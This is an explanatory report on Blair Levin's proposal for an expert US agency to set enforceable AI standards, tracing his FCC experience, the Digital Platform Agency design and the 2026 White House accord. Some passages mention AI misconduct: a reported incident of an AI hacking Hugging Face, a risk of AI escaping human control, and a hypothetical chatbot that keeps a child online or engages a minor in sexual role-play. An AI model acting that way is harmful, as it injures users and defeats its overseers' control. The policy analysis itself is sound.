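# Blair Levin's case for an expert agency to regulate AI and digital platforms

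## Who Blair Levin is and what he learned from regulating telecoms

Blair Levin, an American lawyer and telecommunications policy analyst, argues that the United States needs an expert agency for artificial intelligence and digital platforms. Congress gives an expert agency, a government body with specialist staff, the power to write and enforce detailed rules in one field. The agency Levin proposes would hold companies to enforceable standards and revise them as the technology changes.

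Levin has made the case mostly in short articles and interviews. In Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), he and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), compared standards for AI with the mobile phone standard, which engineers have developed through five generations. In February 2026 he told a Washington conference that the government was "dumb and stupid when it comes to AI" and needed another agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026). Both statements draw on the two periods he worked at the FCC, which regulates telephone service, cable, broadcasting and the radio spectrum.

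Levin was chief of staff to FCC Chairman Reed Hundt from December 1993 to October 1997. *Blair Levin*, a profile by the think tank ITIF, credits him with overseeing the first spectrum auctions and the rules that followed the Telecommunications Act of 1996 (the 1996 Act). He returned to the FCC in 2009 to run the National Broadband Plan, which the agency published the next year. For much of the time since 2001 he has told investors what Washington was likely to do, first at Legg Mason and Stifel Nicolaus and then for about a dozen years at New Street Research. He left New Street in August 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telecom Policy Analyst Blair Levin Leaving New Street Research* (2026). He was also a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution for 11 years, and moved to a similar post at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in October 2025, according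 to Broadband Breakfast's *New Street's Jonathan Chaplin Joining Comcast* (2025). New York University's Center on Technology Policy announced him as a senior fellow on October 13, 2026 (Neenan, *Levin Joins NYU Center on Technology Policy*, 2026). In November, the trade publication Cablefax reported that he had joined Optimal Advisory as a partner and head of its Washington policy work.

### How an expert agency makes rules

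Congress passes a statute that sets goals and gives an agency power over a field, delegating the analysis, rulemaking and enforcement, as Wheeler and Levin describe in Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023). The agency's staff study the problem, publish a proposed rule, take comments from companies and the public, and issue a final rule with the force of law. Anyone the rule harms can ask a federal court to decide whether the agency stayed within the statute.

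The school subsidy known as E-Rate went through all of these stages. The 1996 Act opened telephone and cable markets to competition and left much of the detail to the FCC. It also extended universal service, the old policy of bringing a telephone to everyone, to schools, libraries and rural clinics. The FCC turned the schools and libraries part into a program capped at about $2.25 billion a year and collected the money from carriers. More than 30 phone companies and state governments sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court let the subsidies stand but barred the FCC from assessing carriers on their revenue from calls within a state, so the agency had to rework the funding. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Thirty Years Later, the Telecom Act’s Legacy Remains Unfinished* recounts the episode, drawing on a panel of the officials involved.

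Levin objects to having Congress write the detail into the statute instead, because it finds it very hard to write anything that will last more than a year. He makes this argument in *Beyond Preemption*, a conversation published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The 1996 Act gives him some support. Only 11 years after it passed, the Congressional Research Service concluded that its drafters had barely contemplated the environment that existed by then, according to R Street Institute's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30, Part 4*. AEI's *To Lead in Tech, Congress May Need to Lead Less* also treats the Act as a warning against legislating too precisely, but adds that the digital economy changes faster than either legislation or regulation, which is a problem for Levin too.

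Leaving detail out of a law can also help it pass. Justice Antonin Scalia called the 1996 Act a model of ambiguity. Wheeler and Levin, who both took part in the negotiations, agree but say the ambiguity was essential to winning the votes. Levin says a senator told Hundt that Congress had put in everything one side wanted and then everything the other side wanted. The FCC then had to decide what the text meant. It did so in more than 80 rulemakings by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's count, 110 by Levin's, and over 100 rulemakings and other actions by Wheeler's in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). Years of litigation followed. Christopher Wright, formerly the FCC's general counsel, recalled that every important decision was appealed.

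Levin most values an agency's ability to recover from its mistakes. He told a16z's interviewer that one of the most important things about expertise is understanding when you are wrong and correcting course, since nobody gets a rule entirely right the first time.

### The decisions Levin cites

Levin gave his fullest account of the FCC's record in *Telecom Then, AI Now*, a 2026 podcast from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. He was recalling decisions he had helped make three decades earlier, so the prices, dates and causes he gives come from one participant's memory.

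The earliest of these decisions predates the 1996 Act. A 1993 budget law gave the FCC authority to auction spectrum, the radio frequencies that mobile networks use. Before that, the commission had held comparative hearings, in which lawyers for rival applicants argued over who deserved a license. Levin says favored applicants won licenses and then sold them, so the companies that would build the networks started five to ten years late. There was also little competition, because officials in the early 1980s had thought the market could support only two wireless carriers. Hundt wanted to move fast because only 10 to 20 million Americans then had a mobile phone, and new carriers could sign up people without service far more easily than they could take customers from rivals.

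The FCC consulted Michael Porter, the Harvard Business School authority on competition, about how many carriers to aim for. Porter expected the number to fall over time wherever it started, so he advised choosing the most the market could support and adding one. The FCC designed the auction that opened in December 1994 to produce seven national carriers. Levin thinks the number has since fallen too far, and would prefer four to three. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute who opposed Levin in many of these fights, also praises the FCC's work in opening the wireless market, but he credits the decision to let markets work. The auction relied on both markets and regulators, since bidders set the price and officials decided how many competitors there would be.

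Levin gives more weight to a decision that he says has been overlooked. When a call starts on one network and ends on another, the second company can bill the first a "terminating access charge" for completing it. By his recollection, about 98 percent of voice calls in the mid-1990s ended on a wired line, and the local telephone monopoly charged around 15 cents a minute to complete them. At that rate, 500 minutes of mobile calls to wired phones would have cost the carrier $75 in these charges alone. Before he joined the FCC, Levin ran up mobile bills of $1,200 a month as a young lawyer often on the road in North Carolina.

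The FCC told the local companies that they could charge only their actual cost, and it judged the added cost of one more call to be about zero. Immediately afterward, Levin says, AT&T, then separate from the local companies, introduced its One Rate plan, with 500 minutes at a much lower price, and the mobile phone went from a luxury to a mass-market product. The mechanism is plausible, but the new carriers that the auction was bringing in during the same period would also have pushed prices down, so we can't tell from his account how much of the fall came from the limit on charges.

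It does show the kind of work a regulator's staff has to do. A telephone network serves several lines of business at once, and there is no single correct way to divide its cost among them. The incumbents had a strong incentive to present studies with high cost estimates. The FCC relied on two economists, first Michael Katz and then Joe Farrell, to answer them, and Levin thinks the companies had more people but not better arguments. A legislature would struggle to settle this kind of question in a bill.

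The same issue arose with the early internet, which most people reached by dialing a local number. The local phone companies wanted to charge internet providers for those calls as well, and pressed members of Congress to make the FCC allow it. The FCC refused, so providers could sell unlimited use at a flat rate. Expertise alone was not enough. Steve Case, who ran the internet provider AOL, started a campaign that sent Congress about 400,000 emails, and Levin hints that the FCC may have helped prompt it. He says the emails made it politically possible for the commission to refuse.

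His other example is number portability, the right to keep a telephone number when switching carriers. FCC officials reasoned that few customers would go to the trouble of leaving a carrier that owned their number. Wheeler, who then headed the wireless industry's trade association, lobbied against the rule, arguing that it was too complicated ever to work. He later told Levin that this was the lobbying effort he felt worst about. The example fits Levin's argument because the agency had to judge a technical claim from the people who knew the technology best and had the most to lose, and it judged correctly.

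Levin admits that some of the good results were luck. Rules under the 1992 Cable Act made cable companies that owned channels sell them to satellite broadcasters on equal terms. Satellite television grew, and the cable companies, facing a rival with lower costs, looked for another business and found broadband. Nobody at the FCC had planned this, and Levin calls it one of the great accidents of policy.

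### The competition that collapsed

The 1996 Act centered on a bargain over local telephone service. The Baby Bells, the regional companies left by the breakup of AT&T in the 1980s, could enter the long-distance and video markets. In return, they had to open their "last mile", the wires that run to each customer, to competitors and complete a 14-point checklist before selling long-distance service. Newcomers would lease parts of the Bells' networks at regulated prices until they could build their own. The FCC feared most that the Bells would dominate everything, so it read ambiguous parts of the Act in the newcomers' favor.

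The arrangement depended on the lease price, which had to be low enough for newcomers to enter but high enough that both they and the incumbents still had reason to build. Katz devised a formula called total element long-run incremental cost, which prices each leased part of a network at the future cost of providing it, regardless of what the incumbent has already spent. The companies fought over it in court for years. In 1999 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority to carry out the Act but limited some of its rules on sharing networks. Around 2004 the FCC, by then under Chairman Michael Powell, ended the arrangement. The long-distance companies sold themselves to the local ones, and that form of competition ended.

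Levin says he is not sure that he and his colleagues got the pricing entirely right. He leaves open two explanations for the collapse. One, held by Powell's FCC, is that cable, wireless and the shift from voice to data had made the old contest pointless. The other is that the agency gave up too early and let the Bells buy their rivals. Wheeler is blunter about the wider record, saying that scale won and much of the old AT&T has recombined.

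The episode complicates the theory that expertise helps an agency correct course. Under Powell, an expert agency looked at how the market had changed and reversed itself, yet Levin disagrees with some of what Powell did, even though he thinks Powell acted in good faith. An agency that can revise a rule quickly can also make it worse, and a change of chairman can be enough to cause that.

### The broadband plan and the agenda for AI

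The National Broadband Plan was an attempt to move policy from voice to data before the law caught up. About 250 people worked on it. Levin recalls that download speeds at the time averaged four megabits per second, slow enough to hold back new services. He puts the average now at perhaps 250 or 300. He credits Google with much of the increase, because its fiber networks forced incumbents to invest, and says regulation had little to do with it. In Fierce Network's *‘America used to build the future’*, a 2026 interview, he calls the plan's results a mixed bag and notes that some of the most important outcomes were not in the plan.

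Levin's main regret is that he and his team did not consider what the internet might do to children. In his defense, he says the evidence came later, citing the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who dates the visible harm from about 2012. But he also points out that the FCC had rules to protect children in the broadcast era, so his team could have thought to ask. He does not want regulators to repeat the mistake with AI.

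Levin's advice for the FCC in 2026 starts from there, although he expects nothing from its present leadership, which he regards as working for the president. The advice seems inconsistent with his remark to Thierer that the FCC had outlived its usefulness and that Congress should replace it with a digital regulator. Wheeler and two colleagues had proposed such a regulator in 2020, the Digital Platform Agency. The two positions are compatible if his advice is about what the existing agency could do while Congress decides.

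Levin says the FCC's first job is to become a trusted source of accurate and timely data on the information economy. This view comes from his years on Wall Street, where investors make billion-dollar bets with much better information than he ever had in government, even though policymakers make bets just as large. He dismisses the FCC's annual competition reports as "paper and pen" and wants real statisticians to publish figures weekly or even daily, using AI to collect the data. His model is the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose numbers markets could use because they trusted the bureau. Without good data, he thinks, a regulator can only base its decisions on whom it would like to win.

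The FCC should then open a series of proceedings on how its policies must change for an economy that AI dominates, as they once had to change for broadband. It should ask what networks AI will need, whether everyone will be able to afford them, what universal service now means, and who handles cybersecurity. Levin doubts that the FCC is the right agency to protect children from AI, but he wants it to raise the question anyway because no other part of the government seems to be doing so.

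## The proposed agency and how it would set standards for AI

Most of the detailed design for the agency comes from Wheeler. In *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* (2020), Wheeler, antitrust lawyer Phil Verveer and consumer advocate Gene Kimmelman proposed a Digital Platform Agency (DPA) to regulate the dominant online platforms. They were writing more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so they were mainly concerned with companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. Wheeler later applied the design to AI. His 2024 article with Levin relies on the design's central mechanism, a code of conduct that industry helps to write and government enforces.

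### Why they wanted a new regulator

The three authors thought competition alone would not discipline these companies. A platform becomes more useful as more people join it, so customers tend to gather on one. That platform also collects the most data, uses it to improve the product, and attracts more users. A manufacturer eventually runs into rising costs or a saturated market, but a company built on data can keep growing because it can reuse the same data.

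They saw antitrust suits as at best a partial answer because the suits come too late. Prosecutors have to wait for the conduct and then prove in court that it broke the law, and by then the company may already have won the market. The existing agencies are limited by statutes that Congress wrote for industries that changed slowly. The last important one, the 1996 Act, dealt mainly with networks, not with the platforms that run on them. They point out that the telephone took 125 years to connect a billion people, while Android phones took less than six. A platform can certainly grow faster than a lawsuit proceeds, but the comparison is exaggerated, since Android phones used networks that others had spent decades building.

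They gave the DPA three principles. The first is risk management: the agency would identify significant harms and require companies to reduce them, but companies would decide how to run their products, unlike under older utility regulation, which prescribed operations in detail. The second revives two duties that judges developed under the common law. The duty of care requires a provider to anticipate and reduce harm from its goods or services, and the duty to deal requires the provider of an essential service to give others access to it. Congress would write both duties into the statute in general terms, and the agency would work out what they require of a particular platform. The third, agile regulation, means revising the rules often, much as software companies update their apps.

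### How the agency would make a code

An appendix to the proposal, *A New Approach to Regulation* (2020), describes the DPA's structure and powers. In most respects the agency would resemble the FCC, with several commissioners and a staff of engineers, computer scientists, economists and lawyers. It could demand documents and testimony, penalize companies for inaccurate answers, issue injunctions and levy fines. Anyone claiming harm from a violation would have three years to sue the company in federal court or file a complaint with the agency.

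The main new feature is a Code Council, with half its members from industry and half representing the public. Members would serve three-year terms, meet at least monthly and use the agency's staff. The Council could only recommend a code, and the commissioners would decide.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The agency votes to begin, on its own motion or at the request of the Council, industry or the public | None given |
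| Drafting | The Council gathers evidence and sends the agency a proposed code, with any minority reports | Six months |
| Public review | The agency collects and publishes comments | Three months |
| Decision | The commissioners adopt, reject or amend the code line by line, and publish their reasons | None given |

The procedure would speed up drafting more than any litigation that follows. Its two timed stages take at most nine months together, but the agency's deliberation has no deadline, and a company that disliked the code could presumably challenge it in court, as carriers challenged every important decision under the 1996 Act.

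The DPA could also skip the Council and propose its own rule. It would then accept public comments for up to six months and, except in an emergency, wait at least six months before adopting the rule. Companies would know that the DPA could write the rule without them if they stalled.

Wheeler had seen how voluntary codes work without that threat. As an industry lobbyist, he helped mobile phone companies write a consumer code and found that the need for consensus gave each company a veto. Later, as a regulator, he asked them to add a provision on unlocking phones, which lets customers take a phone they have paid for to another network. All the major companies complied, but some others did not, which made those that had complied unhappy.

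The best evidence in the appendix for a supervised code comes from Britain. An early scheme to let bank customers share their data with rival services failed because the industry resisted. In 2016 the competition regulator ordered nine large banks to create and fund a body to set common standards, under a trustee the regulator appointed. By mid-2020, 90 banks outside the order were following the standards and 70 new services were operating. But the shared systems became widely usable only in late summer 2019, about three years after the order.

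### Extending the design to AI

Wheeler applied the model to AI in 2023, in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*. He argued that existing regulators could not handle AI between them, because each could deal with its effects in its own sector but none would be responsible for the policy as a whole. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had said that there was no AI exception to existing laws. Wheeler agreed, but pointed out that the FTC's main statute dates from 1914.

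The new agency would first identify and quantify the risk, because AI that improves search results or online games needs less oversight than AI that affects personal or national security. It would then bring industry experts together with its own to draft a code, and decide whether the code was acceptable. Finally, it would check compliance and penalize violations. Wheeler's short version does not mention the public representatives, who were to hold half the seats on the Code Council. He also does not explain how to quantify the risks of a technology whose future effects he calls unknown.

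Others were asking for an agency that spring, and at least one wanted it to have more power. *The three challenges of AI regulation* (Wheeler, 2023) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a Senate committee in May that a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain scale. A company needs a license before it can start, whereas a code of conduct lets it build without asking permission and constrains how it behaves. Wheeler and colleagues had stressed in 2020 that no one was proposing to make companies ask permission to innovate.

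### What Levin and Wheeler argued in 2024

In their July 2024 Brookings article on competition and safety, Levin and Wheeler praise the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 pledge whose signatories include Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican, but think such voluntary pledges usually fall short for two reasons. First, one signatory that cuts corners can cause the harm that all the others have avoided, and may push its competitors to cut corners too. Second, the pledges lack enforcement. They overstate this second point a little, since the FTC can sue a company that deceives customers about its own commitments, but a company can avoid most of that risk by making vague promises.

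Levin and Wheeler propose a remedy with three parts. First, the government would supervise a process in which companies and civil society identify problems and write standards, as it already supervises FINRA, the industry body for brokers, and NERC, the industry body for the electricity grid. Second, the market would reward firms that exceed the minimum standards. Third, audits would continue after the standards took effect, with penalties for violations. The market reward is the least developed part, because buyers usually can't see how safe a product is and Levin and Wheeler don't say who would tell them.

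Competitors that write standards together could get into legal trouble, because antitrust law restricts what they may agree on. When the article appeared, the FTC and the Justice Department were investigating deals between AI companies. Levin and Wheeler wanted the investigations to continue, but also wanted the government to announce that it would permit, and even expect, cooperation on safety.

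They took their model from cybersecurity. Some companies had hesitated to warn each other about attacks because their lawyers told them that sharing information with competitors might break antitrust law. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department reassured them in a joint statement that sharing information about cyber threats was highly unlikely to reduce competition, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. The statement was not binding, but it showed companies how the two agencies would analyze a case. Under a similar statement for AI, one developer could, for example, tell another about a trick that makes models give dangerous instructions, but they could not discuss prices.

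The analogy covers only part of what AI companies might want to do together. A report of a flaw resembles a warning about a cyberattack, but a joint promise to delay a powerful model is an agreement to limit output, and Levin and Wheeler say that cooperation on safety should not affect output. A statement like the one from 2014 would not cover a deal between developers to slow down. This matters more now than it did in 2024 because several developers had called for a slower pace by September 2026, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

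In their 2024 article, Levin and Wheeler do not demand a new agency, and they leave open whether the government should clarify the law through an executive order, a joint statement or some other means. Levin's explicit calls for an agency are his qualified support for two Senate bills in 2023 and his remark at the February 2026 conference, "You actually need another agency." Broadband Breakfast reported that he and the other panelists accepted that the FCC or the FTC might be able to do the job, but thought that an agency devoted to the digital economy would protect consumers better. Someone could therefore accept his case for enforceable standards and still prefer to give the work to an existing regulator.

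### An illustration: companion chatbots and minors

The DPA does not exist, so this hypothetical example shows how its procedure might work. It combines the stages proposed in 2020 with the later additions for AI. The concern in the example is that children use companion chatbots, which are AI programs that play the part of a friend or romantic partner.

Suppose a parents' group petitions the agency, which votes to open a proceeding. The staff demand records from the chatbot companies and estimate how many users are under 18, how long they spend talking to the chatbots, and how often the conversation turns to sex or self-harm. They conclude that a homework helper carries little risk and that a companion chatbot that urges a child to stay online carries much more, so they ask for a code that covers only companion chatbots. Their estimate is rough, because records of conversations can't show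 whether a chatbot made a lonely child lonelier.

The Code Council then has six months. Its members agree quickly that a companion must direct a child who mentions suicide to a human helpline, and that it must refuse sexual role-play with minors. They disagree about how a company should determine who is a minor. The industry members want to let users state their own age. Most of the public members want proof, but one objects that this would mean collecting identity documents from everyone, including adults. That member votes with industry, the Council recommends self-declared ages, and the losing side files a minority report.

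After three months of public comment, the commissioners vote. They could reject the whole code and write their own rule, but they adopt the provisions on helplines and role-play and amend the one on age. Under the amended provision, a company must estimate each user's age from behavior and ask for proof only in doubtful cases. The commissioners publish their reasons, which a court may later examine.

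Once the code is in force, auditors open test accounts posing as 13-year-olds. One company's chatbot plays along with a sexual scenario, so the agency fines the company and orders it to fix the chatbot. A parent whose child suffered harm can bring a separate claim. Another company goes beyond the code by limiting how late at night a child can use its product. It earns a safety rating it can advertise, which would be one way to provide the market reward that Levin and Wheeler want.

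A year later the companies start selling companions inside toys. The code was written for products with a screen that could display the helpline's number, and the toys have none. The Council votes to ask for a revision, and the agency starts the procedure again. If Congress had written the provision into a statute, fixing it would have required a new law. Even so, the second round could take nine months or more, and the agency would apply the old rule to the toys until it ended.

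### Access first, then oversight

By February 2026 Wheeler was putting more weight on the duty to deal. In his Brookings essay for the 30th anniversary of the 1996 Act, he describes AI as a stack of layers, with chips at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, models and applications. A company that controls one layer can shut rivals out of the next, as the Baby Bells could by controlling the last mile. He sees the greatest danger in applications. Competition is reducing profits on models, so the companies that own them are moving into applications, where they have reason to favor their own products.

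Levin wants an independent expert agency to act in two steps. It would first require the owners of essential inputs, including computing power and models, to offer access to them on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms, with exceptions for national security and safety. These rules would also cover customers' ability to switch services and the default settings that steer them to one product. The agency would then oversee AI's effects through safety audits, civil rights and consumer protection, and antitrust enforcement.

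Wheeler says the second step is impossible without the first, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see, test or access. But this conflates two kinds of access. A rival needs to buy computing power or build on a model at a fair price, while an auditor needs to inspect the model and the company's records. The DPA proposed in 2020 could have demanded those records even from a company that sold nothing to its rivals. Open access may be worthwhile for competition, but safety audits don't depend on it. Requiring "fair" terms would also bring back the problem the FCC had in pricing leases on the Bells' networks.

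The idea of an enforceable code has since reached discussions of international policy. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, but including government and civil society and making the standards enforceable. It cites the Financial Action Task Force as one precedent. The G7 set up the task force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and those standards had force because financial markets blacklisted those who ignored them.

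### The White House accord

President Trump has chosen self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Each company promises to adopt internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its oversight staff enough power to stop the models from hacking into other systems. Each also promises to hire an independent external auditor to assess the controls and to form a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

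The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

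Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026) that House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the accord as a statement of standards that sets expectations for the industry and provides oversight and transparency. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other because they have so much to lose. He also said outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start.

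Some of this is persuasive. The companies are due to hire their auditors within about three months of signing, when the DPA's Code Council might still have been gathering evidence. They also have something to lose. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class-action suit over an incident in which its AI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But such suits have uncertain outcomes and can begin only after the harm has occurred.

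In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The terms support this objection, since each company writes its own controls, chooses its own auditor and sends the results to its own board. The new deadlines cover when the auditor must start but not when it must finish. Wheeler had already argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published the same month as the accord, that AI labs' decisions must serve the public interest. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

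The accord includes only one of the three parts of Levin and Wheeler's remedy, a version of the audit, and it has no penalties. It also doesn't solve the problem of the least careful member, because developers that did not sign have promised nothing. Before the accord, the White House was reviewing a proposal for an independent regulator of frontier AI modeled on FINRA, according to Lawfare. That proposal was closer to Levin and Wheeler's remedy.

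According to Rugaber and colleagues, the accord accepts that lawmakers and regulators might eventually make its commitments mandatory. Johnson sounded less hopeful about legislation, and said that advances in the technology had already made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

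## Supporters, critics and the points on which they differ

Few people have responded to Levin directly. The main exception is Adam Thierer, who debated him in the a16z conversation. Most other critics were responding to the DPA proposal or the general idea of an AI agency, and most supporters were making their own proposals. Their arguments are still relevant to Levin's case because he relies on much of the same design.

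### Does the country need a new agency?

The idea has had some support in the Senate. In 2022 Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act, and he reintroduced it in May 2023 with Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat. The bill would create a five-member commission that could write rules, investigate companies and fine them. It could also label the biggest platforms systemically important and hold them to stricter rules, including audits of their algorithms. A Code Council would propose codes, as in the DPA. The 2023 version also covers services that mainly offer content generated by algorithms, so it would apply to chatbots.

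Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, went further in July 2023 with the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. Their bill would require the largest platforms to get a license from a new commission, which could revoke it for repeated serious violations. This requirement is closer to the license Sam Altman had asked for than to the code Levin and Wheeler later proposed. Both bills lapsed without a floor vote when that Congress ended in January 2025.

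Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that Kimmelman once led, supported Bennet's bill. Wheeler noted in 2023 that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also endorsed a digital regulator.

Reed Hundt, Levin's former boss at the FCC, made the case again in a chapter of *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, 2026), a volume from the American Enterprise Institute. He proposes an Artificial Intelligence Commission with members from both parties and a mandate from Congress. He thanks Levin for advice on the chapter, so the two men's views are not independent. Hundt gives nine reasons for the commission. The most serious is that AI might manipulate people, help create deadly viruses or escape human control, and that someone in government should be responsible for thinking about these risks. The others include lost jobs, a possible investment crash, electricity for data centers,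 competition with China, and access to AI for schools and people who would otherwise go without.

The breadth of this list weakens the argument. A commission modeled on the FCC could not set the federal budget or retrain millions of workers, and Hundt says an existing agency could do the antitrust work. He is more persuasive in a shorter piece, *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act* (Hundt, 2026), where he argues that AI companies are investing tens of billions of dollars and need to be able to predict what the government will do. Yet about a dozen agencies have named roles in AI policy, a count he got from Anthropic's Claude, and more than a dozen congressional committees oversee some part of it. He wants at least one body of officials to work closely enough with the companies to understand what is happening.

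Others would rather use existing agencies. Lina Khan argued in a 2023 New York Times essay that the FTC already had authority over many of the harms AI could cause, including fraud and collusion. Her case for using existing law immediately is compatible with creating an agency later. Alex Engler, then at Brookings, proposed the same year that Congress widen existing agencies' powers. Each agency could demand records about algorithms that make important decisions in its field, such as hiring or health care, and write rules for the riskiest ones. A new AI agency would have to learn what a labor regulator already knows about how employers discriminate.

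Thierer made a similar argument in his a16z conversation with Levin. He counted 411 federal agencies and said the government should make better use of them. Levin replied that the capacity was scattered "all over the place" and that Congress had given nobody a mandate. Thierer then said he was open to giving new authority to the Commerce Department and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. That brings his position much closer to Levin's. If Congress let the center write binding safety rules, it would in effect be an expert agency, although the president would have more direct control over it than over a commission.

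The most detailed attack on the DPA is *A Poor Case for a "Digital Platform Agency"* (Spiwak, 2021). Lawrence Spiwak, who heads the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, objects that the agency would set its own jurisdiction by deciding which companies were "systemically important". The proposal's test is whether a company controls a bottleneck. The FCC used similar language about internet providers in 2015, so the DPA might reach AT&T and Comcast as well as Google and Facebook. Spiwak concludes that the statute would give the agency "broad and unchecked" powers. The powers would be broad, but calling them unchecked is an exaggeration. Spiwak acknowledges that the DPA would have to follow the same procedural law as other agencies, and companies could also take it to court.

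Spiwak's criticism of the duty to deal is stronger. Wheeler and his coauthors present it as an old common-law principle, but Spiwak points out that judges have since narrowed it. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), a federal appeals court found that companies have no antitrust duty to deal with their rivals, with one limited exception. Congress could still impose the duty, but that would create a broad obligation that today's courts reject. Spiwak adds that nobody can estimate the costs until the proposal explains how the duty would work.

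Spiwak also asks why the FTC couldn't review the codes. Kimmelman had said the FTC had tried and often failed, mainly because it lacked "a big stick". Spiwak counters that it has several, including the power to refer cases for criminal prosecution. That power is a weak threat against a company that ignores a safety standard, because doing so would rarely be a crime. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. But Congress could give it the power to do so, which would probably be quicker than creating a new agency.

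Kimmelman was speaking at a webinar on the DPA, transcribed in Brookings' *Could a New Digital Platform Agency Protect Consumers from Big Tech?* (2020). The speakers mostly discussed whether antitrust law was enough. Leslie Overton, a former antitrust official whose law firm had Google as a client, thought it was enough. She pointed out that Myspace and Yahoo had once looked dominant too, and that companies would fight an agency's rules in court just as they fight antitrust cases. Kimmelman agreed that they would, but said a proposed rule shows the market what the agency expects even while the lawsuit continues. Verveer, the original lead attorney in the case that broke up AT&T, recalled that the case took seven and a half years to settle.

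Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist who consults for Apple and Amazon, argued that some problems are outside antitrust, since no antitrust case could have put air bags in cars. Overton had no real answer, because she was speaking only about competition. Overton's objection therefore doesn't apply to the safety of AI models or the harm to children that worries Levin.

The case for a new agency is strongest for the safety of general-purpose models, which fall outside every existing regulator's sector. Regulators of hiring, lending and medicine already know their fields and mostly need more power and staff, so the case is weakest for AI used in those areas.

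### Can industry help write the rules?

Levin and Wheeler's two models are the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes standards for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

| | FINRA | NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Its staff, with advice from industry committees | Teams drawn mainly from industry, whose drafts then go to a vote of companies and other interested parties |
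| Who approves | Its board, then the SEC for most rules | Its board, then FERC |
| How long it takes | After drafting, the SEC has 45 days from publication, or up to 240 if it opens proceedings | Often more than a year, with no fixed limit |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the industry | Fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day |

NERC's history supports Levin and Wheeler's view that voluntary standards are not enough. Its standards were voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had violated several standards. Congress authorized enforceable standards in 2005, and the first took effect in 2007.

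FERC and NERC have a mixed record on speed. After a rifle attack on a California substation in April 2013, FERC waited until March 2014 to order NERC to write a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November. Protection against cold weather took much longer. After a freeze in February 2011 caused blackouts in Texas and the Southwest, the staffs of FERC and NERC recommended that power plants prepare for winter. Ten years later, a worse freeze killed more than 200 people in Texas. A standard requiring plants to have cold-weather plans took effect only in April 2023.

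NERC's ballot gives the industry a way to delay or weaken a standard. For most of NERC's history, a draft has needed two-thirds of a weighted vote to pass. In 2010 FERC objected that companies could use the ballot to block a standard it had ordered, and NERC then gave its board a way to bypass them. FERC still can't rewrite a standard and can only approve it or send it back. The DPA, by contrast, could act without its Code Council and write its own rule.

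FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, provides the clearest evidence of capture, in which an industry controls its own regulator. Two academic economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, exposed the problem in 1994 when they found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many leading stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The association was supposed to police those dealers, but in 1996 the SEC concluded that they had too much influence over it and that it had failed to enforce its rules against them. Government supervision eventually corrected the problem when the association agreed to separate its regulatory arm from its market and give outsiders at least half the seats on its board.

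FINRA can now punish its members severely. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, a record at the time, and a firm it expels can't do business with the public as a broker. An AI body would need a law to give it similar power, because a developer can currently sell a model without belonging to any such body.

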